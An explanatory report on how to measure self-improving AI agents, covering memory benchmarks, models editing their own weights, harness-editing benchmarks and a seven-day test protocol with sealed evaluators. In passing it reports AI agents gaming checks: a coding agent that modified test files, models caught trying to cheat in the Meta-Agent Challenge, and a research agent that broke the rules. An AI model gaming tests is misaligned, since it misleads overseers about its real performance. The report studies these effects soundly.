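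As a remedy, Lin and colleagues propose training models to load skills and keep following them over long tasks. Liu and colleagues list systems that already train models to make decisions about storing, updating and retrieving notes. They also caution that learning to use a given set of tools does not show that a model can adapt to tools that change after its training. This caution applies to an agent that edits its own harness, because it keeps changing its tools.

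### The same task with and without stored experience

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding et al., 2026) comes closest to measuring assimilated gain directly. It tests personal assistants that keep files and notes between sessions, using 204 sessions in 26 scenarios. In an early session, the agent learns something, such as a user's preference or the steps of a technical procedure. The software then clears the conversation. In a later session, the agent gets a task that depends on what it learned, but the information isn't repeated. The agent does this task once with access to what it stored and once without. The prompt, tools, scoring and random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run) are the same both times.

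With an agent program called Hermes, all seven models did better with their stored experience. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gain ranged from 0.13 for MiniMax-M2.7 to 0.24 for GPT-5.4. Some gain was to be expected, because an agent without its notes had to guess the missing information. The sizes are more informative:

| What the later task requires | Range of gains across seven models |
|---|---|
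| Recalling a fact or preference | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| Using a corrected fact or rule instead of the old one | 0.12 to 0.36 |
| Repeating a technical procedure | 0.03 to 0.19 |
| Consulting a reference that the researchers had already stored | 0.05 to 0.11 |

The last row tests only recall, since the agent did not have to find or store anything, and the gains there were small. The low gains on procedures matter most for the company's coding agent, because much of what it could learn in a week is how to do things.

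A higher score with stored experience doesn't show how the agent achieved it, so Xue and colleagues also checked the logs for signs that the agent had saved, read and updated the right material. With the same model, the agent programs Hermes and nanobot both gained 0.13 from stored experience, but Hermes scored 0.64 on the evidence from the logs and nanobot 0.57. A third program, Agent-Zero, scored 0.08 lower overall with stored experience than with an empty memory, and 0.27 lower on recalling facts.

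Hermes's records showed that it failed at several steps. It stored outdated facts next to current ones and left procedures in old transcripts instead of saving them as skills. It often had the right note but planned its work before checking its notes. Xue and colleagues wrote five fixes and tested each one alone with MiniMax-M2.7. One fix, which blocked the agent from answering until it had read its stored material, raised the average gain from 0.13 to 0.17.

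The agent's assimilated gain grew even though the agent had become worse. Its score with stored experience fell from 0.66 to 0.55, while its score without stored experience fell further, from about 0.53 to 0.38. An agent can increase the difference between these scores by becoming more dependent on its notes, so the gain means little unless the researcher also reports both scores.

With all five fixes, the score returned to 0.66 and the gain rose from 0.13 to 0.15, a smaller change than the variation between repeated runs. The gain on corrected facts was more promising. It doubled from 0.12 to 0.24, although it also varied much more between runs than before. The fixes also interfered with each other. In a separate test on procedures, the gain rose from 0.085 to 0.108 when the researchers removed the fix for storing facts. Removing all of an agent's changes at once therefore measures their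 combined effect, which may be positive even if some of the changes do harm.

### Gains written into the weights

An agent cannot forget to load a change to its weights, but it still has to find a good change and tell it apart from a bad one, and the change still has to work on new tasks.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes *Self-Adapting Language Models* (SEAL), a 2025 system by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues. SEAL first uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for writing training examples that help. The model then writes its own training examples and settings, and gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce errors, trains the model on them. The model therefore chooses what to learn, but an optimizer calculates the new weights.

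Fan and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice math problems and a programming environment in which it could read and overwrite its own weights. The software blocked every form of training, so the model could not use an optimizer to change its weights. In each session, it could run up to 200 pieces of code and had 20 rounds of test runs, which it could use either to answer problems with and without an edit or to examine its *hidden states*, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next.

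The model found that it often failed because it did not stop. In one session, where answers had a limit of 4,096 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words), 80.5% of them ran out of space, but 96% of those that finished were correct. The model compared its hidden states in finished and unfinished answers and took the difference as a direction, *u*. It then changed two tables of weights, *W*, in the eighth layer:

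$$W \leftarrow W - \alpha\, u u^{\top} W$$

This reduces the component of the layer's output along *u* by a fraction α, which the model set to 0.05. On 490 new problems, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

In later sessions, the software tested each edit on 256 reserved problems that the model could not see before the model decided whether to submit it. In the first eight of these sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits, which raised accuracy on the 490 problems by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points. The 0.5-point gain could be due to chance. The best edit raised a single internal setting by the same amount in 48 layers, and fewer answers ran out of space afterwards.

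The three edits did not build on one another, although Fan and colleagues present them as a model that keeps getting better. Every session started from the original weights, and each new edit replaced the one before. The check did not compare a new edit with the one it replaced. On the reserved problems, the second edit had gained 6.6 points and the third only 2.5, so a check that compared those results would have kept the second. The third did better than the second on the new problems, which is why the results rose from one edit to the next. This is evidence of three separate attempts at self-improvement, two of them clearly successful.

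The gains also resemble those of the C++ agent that stopped modifying test files. In both cases, the agent had been losing credit for work it could already do. Fixing that is useful, but it does not show that a model can give itself knowledge or skills it lacked.

In another experiment, the researchers damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one weight table with random noise. The copy's accuracy fell from 58.5% to zero. The undamaged model found the faulty table and limited its extreme values, which brought the copy's accuracy back up to 33%. But it also changed 19 healthy tables, and without those changes the copy would have reached 55%.

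Smaller models in the same family were much worse at editing themselves. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, and the 4-billion one withdrew edits that had left it unable to solve anything. The 9-billion one tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not detect a loss of accuracy. It submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

### An agent that works by day and edits itself at night

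In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, the same group (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B acting as an agent in ALFWorld, a text-only simulated household. A typical task is to cool a mug and put it in a cabinet. By day the agent issues one command at a time, for up to 50 steps. It may reason before each command, but the software cuts off each reply after 512 tokens.

On 46% of its steps, the agent was still reasoning when it hit this limit, so it did nothing. The end of the cut-off reply then appeared in the next prompt as if it had been a command, which made another overlong reply more likely. The agent wasted 27% of the steps that followed a successful one, but 80% of those that followed six or more wasted steps in a row.

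Each night, the agent starts with records of 128 practice tasks it has done with its current weights. It looks for the cause of its failures, writes an edit, and runs itself with and without the edit on the same practice tasks and seeds. The software labels any difference within two standard errors as noise (the standard error estimates how far a result may be off by chance). If the agent thinks the edit is worth keeping, it can ask once for a final check on 256 reserved tasks. The instructions tell it to keep the edit only if the failure it set out to fix has clearly become rarer and the share of completed tasks has not clearly fallen.

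Each new day and night starts from whatever weights the agent has kept, so edits can accumulate, unlike in the sessions on mathematics.

On the first night, the agent found nothing worth keeping. On the second, it tried a late layer of the network and then an earlier one, without effect. It noticed that long replies went wrong in their first few words, moved to layer 16 and made an edit that seemed to lengthen its replies, so it tried the opposite direction. The reversed edit worked once the agent had made it stronger. The agent set α to −10 in the formula above, which multiplies one component of the layer's output by eleven. The edit changed one of the network's 1,184 tables and groups of weights. The night's work took 7.7 hours on a single AI chip.

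In the final check, the share of wasted steps fell by 6.3 points (standard error 1.1). Completed tasks rose by 3.9 points (standard error 2.1), which could be noise. The edit still passed because the rule did not require an increase in completed tasks. This is a sensible way to screen edits when measuring task completion takes a lot of resources, but it accepts them before anyone knows whether they help the agent complete more tasks.

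In this case it did help. Fan and colleagues ran the edited and the original agent on tasks that no night had used, with 48 new seeds for each task:

| Measure | Original agent | Edited agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 41.6% | 45.2% |
| Tasks completed in rooms absent from practice | 37.8% | 42.2% |
| Steps without a command | 45.9% | 39.5% |
| Tokens per attempt | 15,100 | 13,900 |

The two agents differ only in the edit, so the 3.6-point rise in completed tasks (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.2) is an assimilated gain as defined above. An earlier test with eight seeds per task was too noisy, so the researchers ran a larger one, setting its details in advance. The edit also saves about 8% of the tokens on every attempt, so almost all the resources it required were used during the night that produced it. But the test does not show whether an instruction to be brief, or a limit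 higher than 512 tokens, would have worked as well with less effort.

On the third and fourth nights, the agent started from the improved weights but made no further gains. On the fourth, its own tests suggested that it was completing more tasks, but it did no better on the reserved tasks. It withdrew the edit, judging that it was probably fitted to the tasks it had practiced on. Checking against the reserved tasks protected the earlier gain.

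Fan and colleagues call the result multi-round and continual self-improvement, and the loop "recursive by construction". The loop does allow recursion, because the model that edits the weights at night is the one whose weights changed. But after four nights there was only one kept edit, and the changed model had not produced a second. The gain survived the last two nights, but that isn't strong evidence of durability, because nothing changed the weights on those nights. The study shows that an agent can find, test and use one real gain in its weights, but it does not yet show gains that build on each other.

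### Using a lesson before the run ends

The agents described so far learn between tasks or sessions. If the company's coding agent discovers on Tuesday morning that its approach is wrong, a nightly edit comes too late for Tuesday's work. *PILOT in the Loop* (AllSpark Team, 2026) presents an agent that applies lessons during a task.

PILOT runs two or more copies of the same model. One copy, the supervisor, keeps track of the goal while the others, the workers, carry out the task. A worker can report progress or pause to ask a question. The supervisor can stop a worker or send it new guidance, which arrives at the worker's next turn. The supervisor can also write a skill or a note at any time, and every worker that starts afterwards loads it, even during the same task. The agents can thus discover, save and use a lesson within one run.

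PILOT has much of its advantage even when it keeps nothing from earlier tasks. In the first test on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, every task started with a fresh harness. With the model GLM-5.1, PILOT solved 71.9% of the tasks, and Pi, the coding agent it extends, solved 65.7%. The 6-point gain came from correcting work in progress, which is valuable but is not self-assimilation across tasks.

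To test what PILOT could carry over, the AllSpark Team had it repeat the full set of tasks for 20 further rounds. PILOT wrote its skills and notes before it knew whether it had solved a task, and the software kept only those from successful runs. The best score rose from 66.3% to 80.9% with GLM-5.1 and from 68.5% to 80.9% with another model, Kimi-K2.6. The agents also wrote over 40% fewer tokens per task on average, so the skills seem to have been worth the extra tokens needed to read them.

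These gains of 14.6 and 12.4 points are hard to compare with the household agent's smaller ones. They are based on the best score so far, which can never fall, and the best of many noisy scores will usually beat the first. Luck is unlikely to explain everything, because the same method gave Pi a gain of only 2.3 points and another agent, OpenCode, 7.9. A bigger problem is that the tasks were the same in every round, so a skill that PILOT saved after solving a task could help it solve that task again. This is useful to a company whose agent meets the same problems every week, but it is not evidence that the agent would do better on problems it had never seen.

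Long runs are also hard to interpret because an agent carries forward its unfinished work as well as its lessons. *EdgeBench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour attempts, with only the best attempt counted. The continuous run did better, so the agent benefited from more than repeated attempts. But it kept its files as well as its record of feedback, and a half-built program would help even an agent that had learned nothing. To separate the two effects, a researcher could give two copies of the agent the same half-built program and let only one copy keep its notes.

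## How to design a test that runs for days

To test the company's coding agent for a week, engineers can run several copies side by side and give each one the same half-built program every morning. Each copy differs from the self-modifying agent in one respect, so each comparison rules out a different explanation for a higher score.

### A seven-day protocol

The numbers below are examples, which the company would adjust to its own work.

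1. Engineers *save the starting state*: the agent's harness, memory and settings, and the exact version of its model. All copies start from this state and run at the same time. If the supplier changes the model on Wednesday, the change affects every copy.
2. The engineers *divide the tasks* at random into 40 bugs for each day's work, 100 practice bugs for testing edits at night, and 300 held-out bugs for the end.
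3. They *fix the budgets*, here at $2 per bug and $100 per night for writing and testing edits.
4. Each morning, every copy *gets the same 40 bugs* in the same version of the company's software, whatever it did to that software the day before.
5. Each night, the copies that may change *propose, test and apply edits*, using the day's records and the practice bugs.
6. The software *logs every proposed edit*, including rejected ones, with its test results and cost. It also saves each copy's state.
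7. After the seventh night, the engineers freeze all the copies, and a sealed evaluator *grades them on the held-out bugs*.

Fixed budgets are necessary because an agent can often raise its score by spending more. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave every version of their agent the same number of dollars per task. This budget covered the model's tokens and the cost of running the programs it wrote, so a higher score had to come from using the money better.

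Sealing the evaluator takes more than an instruction not to look at the held-out bugs. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) has models edit an agent inside a closed environment that contains neither the final tasks nor the software that enforces the budget. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the password for the final test into the working environment only after the editing time has run out. The company could take both precautions.

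The log should include rejected edits because an improver can fail either by proposing poor edits or by choosing poorly among good ones. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), which tested agents on financial trading, found the second problem. The agents wrote notes and skills that would have brought substantial gains on held-out tasks, but the ones they kept brought consistently smaller gains. With a full log, the company can grade the rejected edits after the week ends and see which problem its own agent has.

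### Four copies and what they test

The *self-modifying agent* keeps its edits from one night to the next and may also rewrite the instructions it follows when reviewing its work. The *frozen predecessor* is Monday's agent, kept unchanged all week and given the same bugs.

The *daily-reset agent* never has more than one night's edits. Each evening the software restores Monday's version of the agent, which reads the day's records, edits itself on the usual $100 budget and works the next day in its edited form. The *fixed-improver agent* keeps all its edits, but Monday's improver makes them all.

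| The self-modifying agent compared with | Claim that the comparison tests | Explanation that it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The frozen predecessor | The week's edits help | The bugs got easier, or the supplier improved the model |
| The daily-reset agent | Edits from several nights add up | One night of editing gives the whole gain |
| The fixed-improver agent | The changes to the improver help | Monday's improver would have done just as well |

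Suppose the self-modifying agent fixes 62% of the held-out bugs, the frozen predecessor 58%, the daily-reset agent 60% and the fixed-improver agent 61%. The week's edits then add 4 percentage points, which is the assimilated gain. Keeping edits for longer than a day adds 2 points, and changing the improver adds 1. These three gains overlap, so they should not be added together.

If luck can't explain these differences, the company's agent has improved itself recursively, but most of the improvement did not depend on recursion. A company that looked only at the 4-point gain might credit recursion with all of it.

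The self-modifying agent spends $180 a day, while the frozen predecessor spends $80 on bugs and nothing at night. Another copy of the predecessor could spend the $100 difference on second attempts at the day's bugs. If that copy fixed as many bugs as the self-modifying agent, the edits would still be a real improvement, but the company could have bought the same result without them. The edits would start to pay off only if they kept working after the nightly spending stopped.

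The fixed-improver comparison is the hardest to interpret. By Thursday, the two agents have different harnesses and failure records, so the gap between them on Sunday reflects the week's history as well as the quality of the improvers. Testing improvers directly requires restarting them from a common point.

### Elapsed time, computation and generations

A *generation* is one round of proposing a changed agent and grading it. A seven-day test with one edit a night has only seven generations, which are enough to show whether edits from different nights add up, but too few to estimate well whether the gains are growing.

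Grading takes most of the resources. In its main run, Srikanth and colleagues' system, AIDE², worked through 99 proposals in eight days, about one every two hours, because each proposed agent had to complete a whole set of research tasks. A one-day test would have ended after about a dozen proposals.

Extra machines let a test try more changes in each generation without making the generations follow each other much faster. Ten machines can grade ten changes to the current agent at once, but they can't grade changes to the next agent until it exists. This limit matters because claims about accumulated or recursive improvement depend on running many generations in sequence.

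A test should report elapsed time, computation and generations separately. *Evo-Bench*, which measures how well a model can improve another model's harness, limits a run to 48 hours, 20 rounds and 1,000 steps by the editing model. GPT-5.6 Sol used all 20 rounds and cost more than $500. Qwen3.7-Max stopped after 15 rounds and about 200 steps, and cost less than $40. Under the same time limit, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher, 46.3 to 41.5, but Qwen3.7-Max was the better improver per dollar.

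*Evo-Bench* doubled the time budget from 24 to 48 hours for two models, and both scored higher. But it also doubled the rounds and steps, so the result does not show which of the three changes raised the scores.

Long runs also expose failures that a short test would miss. AIDE²'s starting agent puts the full history of its work into many of its prompts, so those prompts keep growing. When Srikanth and colleagues gave it a larger budget on programming contests, 48 runs ended early because of errors related to the model's context limit. On *Evo-Bench*, models often found a good harness early and then damaged it with later changes.

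This kind of damage may not appear in every run. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* froze agents' notes and skills at successive points and tested each version on new tasks. Most losses of earlier abilities occurred in a minority of runs, so a company that ran its test only once might easily see none.

Because the company saves the agent's state each night, it can likewise grade all seven versions on the held-out bugs after the week ends, and it may find that Wednesday's agent was better than Sunday's. The daily bugs should also be related, as they are in ordinary maintenance, so that the agent can apply one day's lessons on the next. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long series of related tasks and found that the updates the agents saved did not necessarily improve their later work.

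### Measuring the improver

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues introduced improvement@*k* to measure an improver separately from the agent it works on. They take an improver *M* and a starting agent *A*, and let *M* produce up to *k* new agents from *A* and its descendants. *M* itself stays the same throughout. The measure is

$$\text{improvement@}k = S_{\text{test}}(A^{*}) - S_{\text{test}}(A)$$

where *A*\* is the new agent with the best score on a separate validation set. Choosing on one set of tasks and scoring on another keeps a lucky validation score from counting as improvement.

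If Monday's improver can raise the company's agent from 58% to 60% within 20 attempts, its improvement@20 is 2 points. If Sunday's improver can raise the same agent from 58% to 63%, its improvement@20 is 5 points. Because both improvers start from the same agent, the difference does not depend on what else happened during the week.

The measure counts agents produced rather than money spent, so an improver that uses ten times as much computation per attempt can look better than it is. The measure also depends on the starting agent. In Hyperagents, the starting agents scored zero on grading mathematics solutions, so part of the 0.630 gain may have come from fixing the answer format, as in paper review.

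The *ignition test* compares two improvers directly. Srikanth and colleagues reason that self-improvement can accelerate only if a discovered agent is better at driving further improvement than the agent that discovered it. They ran two groups of three 50-step runs. Every run began with AIDE₄₇ as the agent to improve, the best agent AIDE² had found in its first 50 steps.

In one group AIDE₄₇ also did the rewriting. In the other, the rewriting was the job of AIDE_human, a research agent that engineers had developed over two years and that had driven the original run. The result is the difference in average final grade:

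$$D = \bar{g}(\text{new improver},\ a_0) - \bar{g}(\text{old improver},\ a_0)$$

Here *a*₀ is the common starting agent. The two averages ended 0.002 apart, too close to separate with three runs each.

Human engineers built the old improver, and it is not an earlier version of AIDE₄₇. Even a clear result would therefore show only whether AIDE₄₇ matches the engineers' agent at rewriting, not whether it has become better at rewriting than the agent it evolved from. Adding a third group, in which that original agent does the rewriting, would answer the second question.

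*Recursive gain* brings in cost. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, calls the gain positive if a system contributes to a successor that needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or that gets a bigger improvement out of equal resources and information. If *W*ₖ(*d*) is the work that system *k* needs for an improvement of size *d*, the first condition is

$$W_{k+1}(d) < W_k(d)$$

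If Monday's improver spends $400 to add 5 points and its successor adds another 5 for $300, the recursive gain is positive. Sunehag calls self-improvement recursive only if such gains continue along a sequence of systems.

This standard can be much stricter than beating a frozen improver. If the easy bugs have run out, the successor may need $600 to gain 5 points where Monday's improver would have needed $900. The successor is the better improver, but improvement has still become more expensive, so the gain is negative if "comparable" means an equal number of points. The gain is also negative for the self-rewriting improver in the ratio model with *r* = 0.6, if each round costs the same.

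Sunehag also explains how progress can speed up while each improvement takes more work. If an improvement needs 50% more computation than the last, but the laboratory now has three times as many machines, the improvement takes half as long. The laboratory's progress is accelerating in calendar time, even though its recursive gain is negative.

### Why the best agent may have poor descendants

A system that can make only 99 proposals has to choose carefully which agents to modify next. The Darwin Gödel Machine favors agents with high scores. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) question the underlying assumption that an agent good at coding tasks will also have good descendants.

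A high-scoring agent may be hard to improve because its score depends on many special rules that make its code hard to change, or because it is close to the limit of its design. A weaker agent may have just acquired a good way of recording its failures, which fixes no bugs today but makes the next edit better.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent by its *clade*, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. As *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the method, it pools test results across the clade. If agent *b* has passed *s* tasks and failed *f*, the success rate for the clade *C*(*a*) of agent *a* is

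$$\hat{P}(a) = \frac{\sum_{b \in C(a)} s_b}{\sum_{b \in C(a)} (s_b + f_b)}$$

Suppose agent X passes 30 of 60 tasks and its three children pass 20, 18 and 22. Its clade has passed 90 of 240, or 37.5%. Agent Y passes 24, but its children pass 33, 30 and 33, so its clade has passed 120 of 240, or 50%. A rule based on the agents' own scores selects X, but a rule based on clade scores selects Y.

The system uses *Thompson sampling* to choose which agent to expand. For each agent's clade, it draws a plausible success rate at random from a *Beta distribution*, which is wide when the clade has few results and narrow when it has many. It then expands the agent whose clade has the highest draw. A new agent can therefore be chosen before it has many descendants, even if another clade has a higher observed success rate.

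Wang and colleagues report a mismatch between agents' coding scores and their potential for self-improvement. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses clades to choose parents, outperformed earlier self-improving coding systems on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot while using less processor time. An agent it developed with the small model GPT-5 mini matched the best human-designed agents on another set of repair tasks when run on GPT-5. The comparison with earlier systems supports choosing parents by their descendants, but it was between whole systems, so other design differences may have contributed to the result.

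Hyperagents provides separate evidence that agents with similar scores can differ greatly in their ability to improve. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine after rewriting its fixed instructions by hand for paper review and robot reward design. Its best agents scored 0.590 and 0.348, not significantly below the 0.710 and 0.372 of Hyperagents. But when agents from those runs had to improve a grader for mathematics, their improvement@50 was 0, compared with 0.630 for agents from Hyperagents. Some of this difference may come from the Darwin Gödel Machine's handwritten instructions, which were still in use and did not suit the new task.

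A clade's success rate is more useful for choosing parents than for evaluating an improver. Descendants inherit their ancestor's skill at the tasks, so a clade can have a high rate even if none of its members improved on that ancestor. The average can also hide one excellent descendant among many poor ones. Improvement@*k* avoids both problems, but it requires a separate set of runs for every improver, which is too much computation to do each time a system picks a parent.

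### How many runs a comparison needs

The 0.002 difference in the ignition test shows how expensive a comparison of improvers can become. For two groups of independent runs, the number needed in each is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the true difference and σ the standard deviation between runs of the same kind. The value *z*₀.₉₇₅ = 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5%. The value *z*₀.₈₀ = 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

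Assume that σ is 0.01. This figure is chosen for illustration and is not a measurement from AIDE². Then

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.01^2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.002^2} \approx 390$$

| True difference | Runs needed per group, if σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | 392 |
| 0.005 | 63 |
| 0.01 | 16 |
| 0.02 | 4 |

The formula slightly overstates the chance of detecting a difference between small groups, because their deviation is uncertain. With three runs per group, as in the ignition test, the true difference would have to be about 0.03 to have an 80% chance of being detected.

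Two groups of 392 runs each, with 50 steps per run, would require the software to grade about 39,000 agents. At the pace of AIDE²'s main run, each run would last about four days. A laboratory with 784 copies of the equipment could finish in four days, whereas a laboratory with one copy would need more than eight years to do the same computation.

The assumed standard deviation may also be too small for other kinds of test. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, a third of the model-task combinations had a standard deviation above 0.1 across three runs. At 0.1, detecting a difference of 0.002 would take about 39,000 runs per group.

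No one needs to detect so small a difference, however. A researcher should decide in advance what difference would matter and choose enough runs to detect it. If only a difference of at least 0.01 would justify replacing the old improver, 16 runs per group would be enough under the same assumption.

If σ is 2 percentage points in the company's test, detecting the 4-point gap between the self-modifying agent and its frozen predecessor takes only four runs per group by the formula, or about six after allowing for the small sample. Detecting the 1-point gap that would show recursion takes 63. Testing whether the agent improves its improver would therefore take over ten times as many runs as testing whether it improves itself.

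Testing on more held-out bugs would measure each final agent more precisely, but it would not remove the variation between runs. An agent may happen on a good edit in one run and never find it in another, and only more runs can show how often that happens.

### What existing benchmarks cover

*Evo-Bench*, HarnessOpt-Bench and the Meta-Agent Challenge all measure how well a model can build or improve an agent. On *Evo-Bench*, the tested model edits a single harness that another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, uses for web search, office work and general tasks. The tested model gets 160 practice tasks, and the final score comes from 448 others. The starting harness scores 29.7. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score to 46.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 to 45.8, close to the 47.5 scored by a combination of human-engineered harnesses.

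Most of the improvement came from search, where GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score from 11.7 to 44.5 after adding the missing tools for searching and reading the web. It gained only 3.2 points on office work and 11 points on general tasks. Its final score on general tasks was 59.4, compared with 56.3 for the human-engineered harness, but the category has only 64 tasks, so the lead amounts to two tasks in a single run.

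Each model had only one run, so the half-point gap between the top two means little. The researchers also selected tasks where better harnesses had improved results in earlier trials. This makes the benchmark more sensitive to harness changes, but those changes would probably help less on an ordinary mix of tasks.

HarnessOpt-Bench uses a separate starting harness for each of four existing benchmarks. It reports *normalized gain*, the share of the possible improvement that a model achieves:

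$$g = \frac{S(\text{final}) - S(\text{start})}{1 - S(\text{start})}$$

Claude Opus 5 had a gain of 0.67 on OfficeQA, a set of questions about business documents, which corresponds to raising the score from 0.34 to about 0.78. The best unmodified agent program that anyone could download scored 0.73, less than the harness Opus 5 had improved. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the best gain was 0.28, which corresponds to a final score of about 0.45. An unmodified downloadable program scored 0.61 on that benchmark.

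Ursekar and colleagues ran five models three times on each task in each of three coding programs, for a total of 180 runs. That was enough to rank seven of the ten pairs of models clearly, with Opus 5 above all the others. They also varied the starting harness. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, the average gain fell from 0.310 with a starting harness that did not work to 0.023 with the strongest one, and on Terminal-Bench it fell from 0.309 to 0.019. Yang and colleagues' C++ agent likewise made its steep gains from a bare start.

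In the Meta-Agent Challenge, a model has to write an agent for each of five kinds of task, including mathematics and software repair, within 12 or 24 hours. The models' agents beat the average score of the best human-designed agent in only 5 of 39 combinations of model and task. Claude Opus 4.7's agent did so on Terminal-Bench, scoring 0.393 against 0.326. Results varied widely between runs. For example, the agents that Opus 4.6 wrote for software repair scored 0.600, 0.512 and 0.216. Lu and colleagues also caught some models trying to cheat.

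These scores become outdated quickly. In HarnessOpt-Bench, the newest of five releases clearly outperformed the oldest for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the oldest had come out only eight months earlier. The Meta-Agent Challenge, published in June 2026, tested models that are now several releases old.

| Part of the protocol | *Evo-Bench* | HarnessOpt-Bench | Meta-Agent Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
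| Limits | 48 hours, 20 rounds, 1,000 steps | Evaluations and the edited agent's tokens, but not the editing model's own computation | 12 or 24 hours, and quotas for model calls |
| Hidden final tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runs per condition | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison with the starting agent | Yes | Yes | No, since the model writes a new agent |
| Comparison of different improvers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
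| Daily reset | No | No | No |
| Improver that changes itself | No | No | No |

All three benchmarks compare improvers, which is the hardest part of the company's test to do well. But each improver is a fixed model in a fixed harness, and it works on a separate agent, so none of the benchmarks can show recursion. They also leave out ordinary work between edits, so they can't show whether an agent learns from doing it.

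HarnessOpt-Bench could become an ignition test with one added step. After a model improves an agent's harness, the researchers could run the model inside that new harness, have it edit the original agent again, and compare the result with what it produced using the old editing harness. The existing data give some reason to expect a modest effect. The coding programs that developers build for their own models had no consistent advantage over general ones, winning 10 of 20 comparisons with one general program and 6 of 20 with another.

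## What long autonomous runs have found

Agents have spent days or weeks improving programs, models and other agents with little supervision. In most of these runs the improver itself did not change, so the runs are evidence of repeated improvement. Only a few experiments have compared a changed improver with the one it replaced.

### Tuning a small model for days

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reported that he had left a coding agent to speed up the training of a small language model. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes the system, which Karpathy calls autoresearch. The agent can edit only one file of training code. After each edit, it trains the model for a fixed time and keeps the edit if the model's error on text outside its training data falls. In two days it tried about 700 edits and kept about 20.

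An agent that makes 700 noisy comparisons will keep some edits by luck, so Karpathy applied the 20 edits to a model twice as deep. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), which retells Karpathy's post, the time this larger model needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Lucky edits alone are unlikely to have produced this 11% saving.

Autoresearch improves one program but leaves the agent itself unchanged, a distinction that *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) also draws. Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods for automatically tuning models. He replied that his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments, which the older methods could not do. If he is right, the agent is better at improving programs than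 those methods were, but it still does not improve itself.

Karpathy expects the method to work on any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate". Small models can be evaluated quickly, and autoresearch finished an experiment about every four minutes. Evaluating a research agent efficiently is much harder, because the agent has to do research before it can be graded.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a similar two-week project in which the company had two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, try to reduce the number of training steps a small model needs to reach a target error. The agents could change the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into new weights) and related settings. They made about 10,000 training runs, which took about 14,000 hours of AI chip time. Claude Code's best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer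 than the human record of 2,990.

The agents needed help from staff, who intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the work, but also when an agent broke the rules, fixated on one method or needed a restart. In the first session, Claude Code spent a total of about 22 hours stopped, waiting for instructions, although it had been told to carry on. Codex almost never stopped, but it sometimes spent hours adjusting the same few settings.

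In one session, every idea had to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The record came from combining and tuning methods that human competitors had published. Claude Code found one of the most useful of these methods, Contra-Muon, only because staff restarted it and it then looked up the latest public proposals.

Claude Code's results improved with each session, from 3,100 steps to 3,040 and then 2,930. It kept notes from earlier sessions, so the improvement could be self-assimilation. But the instructions also changed between sessions, and people kept publishing better methods. Running a copy of the agent without the notes would have shown how much the notes contributed.

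### AIDE²: eight days of rewriting a research agent

Srikanth and colleagues built AIDE², which applies this kind of search to the research agent itself. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program and a score to improve. It tries one version after another until it has used up a fixed budget, then returns the version it selects as best. In the outer loop, a second research agent reads the code and grades of earlier inner agents and rewrites the best agent so far.

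The outer agent was the engineers' own AIDE_human, running on Claude Opus 4.7. The inner agents all ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper Google model. Grading a rewrite costs far more than writing it, so it made sense to use the expensive model only for the writing. Gemini 3 Flash also did at least as well on the tasks, at the budgets in the experiment, as the more expensive models the researchers tried.

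The grade of an inner agent *a* is its average score over *T* tasks:

$$g(a) = \frac{r^{\text{priv}}(\hat{x}_1) + r^{\text{priv}}(\hat{x}_2) + \dots + r^{\text{priv}}(\hat{x}_T)}{T}$$

Here *x̂*ₜ is the solution the agent returns for task *t*, and *r*ᵖʳⁱᵛ is that solution's score on private data. While working, the agent sees only a public score computed on other data. Each task involves training machine-learning models, solving optimization puzzles like those in programming contests, or improving other agents' harnesses.

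The private grade changed which rewrites were accepted. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that ran successfully had beaten the best agent so far on the public score, and a loop that used only that score would have accepted them.

The run's starting agent, AIDE₀, was a simplified version of an older research agent and had a grade of 0.703. In eight days the outer agent made 99 proposals, and the software accepted seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The last, AIDE₈₅, had a grade of 0.778, compared with 0.749 for AIDE_human. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites. The detailed results below come from the first run, which had the most accepted rewrites, so they may be better than typical.

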